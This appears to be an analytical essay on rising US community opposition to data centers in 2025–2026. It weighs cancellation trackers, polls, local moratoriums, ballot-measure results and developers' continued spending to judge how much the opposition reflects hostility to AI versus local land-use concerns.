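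Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, used its own tracker to count 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, put the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion, half of Heatmap's figure. Johnson's article values all the projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million, but almost certainly means $271 billion. Even divided among only the third quarter's 16 projects, $271 million would average just $17 million each.

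The dollar totals could be too low or too high. Only about 60% of data center projects disclose their planned investment, according to Heatmap, so a tracker has to leave out the value of the others. But developers can also announce a huge project before they have the money, customers or electricity for it. Canceling a project that would never have been built costs the AI industry nothing, whatever its announced value. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centers, has criticized reports that treat unfounded announcements as fact and misunderstand how long construction takes. Its analysts agree that developers are delaying and canceling some projects, but they found others on schedule.

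### From cancellations to public opinion

A rising number of cancellations doesn't have to mean rising hostility. Three things determine it:

cancellations = projects proposed × share contested × share of contested projects canceled

The number of proposals depends on demand for computing. The other two factors depend partly on what residents think, but also on how well they organize and how local officials vote.

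In Heatmap's figures, cancellations rose from 25 a year to 20 a quarter, which is 3.2 times the pace. About 40% of contested projects had ended in cancellation as of 2025, Gizmodo reported, compared with about half of those that met a backlash in the first nine months of 2026. The higher cancellation rate accounts for a factor of only 1.25 (50 divided by 40). The remaining factor of about 2.6 must come from an increase in contested projects, either because developers proposed more or because residents fought a larger share of them.

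The building boom surely accounts for part of that. Heatmap's 2025 article *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground* (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard") noted that opposition appears most often where developers propose and build the most data centers. Virginia, the industry's longest-standing center, had more opposition than any other state. That is what one would expect if each new project were as likely to annoy its neighbors as the one before.

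The tracking has also improved. Heatmap began following contested projects in the spring of 2025. By the time of that article it had found almost 100, and it called its data "preliminary and likely an undercount". In early 2026 it logged about as many more in a single quarter. Many of those fights were new, but researchers who have been doing this for a year also know better where to look. Heatmap must have compiled its totals for 2023 and 2024 in hindsight, when it would have been easy to miss a developer who quietly gave up.

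Data Center Watch's count of opposition groups may have a similar problem. Its first report listed 142 groups in 24 states. Fortune (2026) reported that the number rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, but only to 843 by the end of June. Many state legislatures meet early in the year, which could explain why the count rose by 437 in one quarter and by ten in the next, but so could a one-time improvement in finding groups. The count also treats a Facebook group with a dozen members the same as a statewide organization. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead analyst, told Fortune that he was especially surprised by how much the groups had grown in size, which the count doesn't measure.

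TechSpot reports a figure that seems to avoid these problems. The projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. But Data Center Watch looks for opposition, so it is more likely to notice projects that have opponents, and the share among all new projects is probably lower.

Some cancellations have little to do with AI. In early July 2026, the developer Quality Technology Services abandoned plans for a 2,100-acre data center near Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia after protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global. People who want to protect a Civil War battlefield would probably also have opposed other large developments there, such as a shopping mall.

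Opponents can block a data center without majority support. The small city of Howell, Michigan, turned one down in 2025 after so many people came to object that officials held the hearing in a high school gymnasium. In Indianapolis, Google withdrew a proposal minutes before local officials were expected to reject it, although the school district that would have received the tax revenue supported the project. Heatmap describes both cases. A large turnout at a hearing can persuade officials, but it is weak evidence of what other residents think.

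### Polls on local data centers

Polls are a better guide to how many people object. Gallup found 71% of Americans opposed to a data center in their area, which is separate from the 71% in YouGov's poll who said AI is moving too fast. Heatmap Pro's May poll found about seven in ten opposed, YouGov found 60%, and another poll, covered in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*, found 59%.

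Heatmap's result is the most informative because it can be compared with an earlier one. In August 2025, only about four in ten were opposed. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* describes the public then as roughly evenly divided, and Fortune (2025) cited a September poll in which 44% of Americans would welcome a data center nearby. By May 2026, more than half "strongly" opposed one.

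A rise of about 30 points in nine months is far too large to be chance, and far larger than any recent change in opinion of AI itself. Pew's measure of concern about AI rose by only two points between 2025 and 2026. If people had turned against data centers because they had turned against AI, concern about AI should have jumped too. More likely, millions of people who were already uneasy about AI, or had no strong view of it, learned within a few months what a data center is and decided they didn't want one.

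The data center results are therefore the best evidence that something changed shortly before the "hate wave" headlines. They also meet the other half of the definition of a backlash, because people went to hearings and signed petitions. TechSpot reported that one petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures on Change.org during the second quarter. People outside Tennessee can sign it, so the total doesn't show how many of the project's neighbors objected.

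Heatmap found that young people were the most opposed to a local data center, while YouGov found that they were the least opposed. This may be because Heatmap polled only registered voters and YouGov also included people who aren't registered. Young adults who register are probably more interested in politics than those who don't, and more likely to have followed the fights over data centers. But if YouGov's young registered voters were also the least opposed, registration could not explain the difference. Young people in YouGov's poll may also have been less opposed simply because more of them had no opinion.

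This conflict also weakens the argument against a link between electricity bills and the pace of AI, because that argument compared young people's answers in Heatmap's poll with those in YouGov's. The two pollsters get different results for young people even when they ask about the same subject, so different samples may explain part of the contrast.

### Whether people object to the land use or to AI

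The advisory firm Milltown Partners found that 8% of Americans who say they oppose data centers live near one, Fortune (2026) reported. That figure means little without knowing what share of all Americans live near a data center, and it does not show that the other 92% object to AI itself.

Suppose that 70% of Americans are opposed. The opponents who live near a data center are then

0.08 × 0.70 = 5.6%

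of the whole population. If 8% of all Americans live near one, 70% of those neighbors are opposed (5.6 divided by 8), exactly the national average, and living near a data center makes no difference. If 16% live near one, only 35% of the neighbors are opposed, which would suggest that people mind data centers less once they have one. The low figure of 8% is compatible with either possibility.

Someone can also have a personal stake without living near an existing data center. Most of the fights are over data centers that haven't been built, and a farmer who opposes one planned for the next field belongs to the 92% until it opens. The pollsters also asked about a data center in the respondent's own area, which encouraged everyone to answer as a neighbor, including people no developer will ever approach.

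Opponents' arguments are mostly local. Data Center Watch's first report listed concerns about higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. In 2025 Heatmap heard complaints about prime farmland and a disappearing way of life, much like those solar and wind developers had heard for a decade. Republicans and Democrats agreed with the arguments about water and electricity at similar rates. This supports Yglesias's objection that the fights are about local impacts.

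Other evidence suggests the issue has spread beyond the places where developers want to build. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, lists communities that restricted data centers before anyone had proposed one there. In August, Harpersville, Alabama, paused them for six months because developers had approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, paused them through 2031. Officials in places like these were reacting to what they had heard from elsewhere, but they still gave local reasons. Independence County cited its limited water supply, and others wanted time to write land-use rules.

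Officials' reasons may differ from residents' reasons. A county can defend a decision based on water or noise more easily than one based on dislike of AI, so opponents who object to AI have a good reason to talk about water at a hearing. Some people probably come because a zoning hearing is one of the few places where an ordinary person can get in the way of an AI company.

A poll could separate opposition to AI from opposition to the building itself by describing the same building to everyone, with the same size, noise and use of power and water. A random half of the respondents would read that it would run AI, and the rest that it would store hospital records. If opposition was about equally high in both halves, cancellations would be poor evidence of hostility to AI. If opposition was much higher in the AI half, that would mean people object to AI as well as to the building.

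### Moratoriums

Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by early August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to impose a moratorium on new data centers, meaning a temporary halt to construction or permits. Some pauses work indirectly. In April, a utility authority serving the Ypsilanti area, near Detroit, stopped providing or approving water and sewer services for data centers for a year. This denied water to projects including one that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory were developing, Fortune (2026) reported.

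States have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature passed a bill in the spring to pause new data centers needing 20 megawatts or more until 2027, but the governor vetoed it. New York became the first state with a statewide moratorium on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. The order halts new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air quality and the state's climate goals, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). It lasts for up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

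As of July, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay new data centers. S&P Global reported that six of the bills had failed and Maine's had ended in a veto. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott paused grid connections statewide and ordered an audit. Heatmap's $260 billion figure excludes some projects stalled by state moratoriums because they may still go ahead.

Moratoriums are an ambiguous sign of public feeling. Some officials may want the tax revenue but need a few months to write rules because their zoning code doesn't mention data centers. Others may want a ban but find a pause easier to defend. The length of a moratorium gives some indication of the motive. Santa Fe County in New Mexico set aside 18 months to draft its regulations, which seems plausible for the job. Independence County's pause of more than five years is close to a ban.

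### Local votes

Ballot measures show more directly what residents want, because they count everyone who votes, not just those who attend a hearing. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by 2,710 to 1,371 that the city must get their approval before creating large special tax districts, which cities use to subsidize development. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* gives the result as 66% to 34%. In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent data center ban in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*).

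Opponents of data centers won all six local votes held before November. On November 3 they won 40 of 41, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

| Outcome on November 3 | Measures |
|---|---|
| **Voters approved limits or opposition** | **27** |
| Full bans | 5 |
| Partial bans | 12 |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
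| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| **Voters rejected measures favorable to data centers** | **13** |
| Non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Rezoning, permitted use or a developer's terms | 6 |
| **Voters rejected a limit** | **1** |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. In Maine, where the governor had vetoed the statewide pause, voters approved three local moratoriums and a partial ban.

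A record of 46 wins in 47 votes is too lopsided to be an accident, but the votes were not spread evenly across the country. Bonatesta counts 21 of the 41 November measures in Ohio. Four of those were in Wilmington, where opponents had petitioned to overturn the rezoning of four parcels for a single $6 billion data center. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are strong enough to collect the signatures. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents gathered about 2,800 of the about 5,000 signatures they needed, so the measure never went to a vote.

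That selection doesn't explain all the results. Seven of the November measures were only statements of support for data centers, and voters rejected all seven. Opponents are unlikely to have written those measures, and a yes vote wouldn't have committed the town to anything. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, have further votes scheduled for December.

### Developers' lawsuits and continued spending

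Local opposition doesn't always succeed. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, Fortune reported. Opponents in Independence, Missouri, wanted a referendum on tax incentives for a data center, but a judge ruled in March that the incentives were not subject to one.

Developers have also gone to court. In Marana, Arizona, a group submitted about 2,800 signatures for a referendum on a decision to rezone 600 acres for a data center campus. The town clerk rejected the signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. The group then asked to withdraw the petitions, and the clerk refused. Fremont Peak Properties, a company on the developer's side, sued to have the withdrawal accepted, while a residents' group sued to have the petitions accepted, according to Ballotpedia.

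Meanwhile, technology companies are still increasing their spending. The Next Web put the largest companies' capital spending for 2026 at over $690 billion, and Fortune put it at $725 billion in June. By October, Heatmap cited an expected total of more than $800 billion. These estimates may not cover the same companies. But in August, Egan (2026) reported in *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear* that four large companies had raised their spending plans and that government data showed data center investment growing in the second quarter. The "cracks" in the title were investors' worries about some companies' plans.

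The cancellations are small compared with what developers have planned. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American data center projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to begin construction between 2026 and 2030. The 20 canceled in the first quarter equal 0.6% of these projects. The $260 billion that Heatmap counted over nine months equals about 9% of their value, which would be a considerable loss if that rate continued for five years.

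Spending and cancellations can rise together for a while, because this year's money mostly goes to projects that won approval earlier. A developer rejected by one county can also try another, so a cancellation means a delay of some months and a new site. Relocating becomes harder as restrictions spread. After Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighboring city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted its own one-year moratorium.
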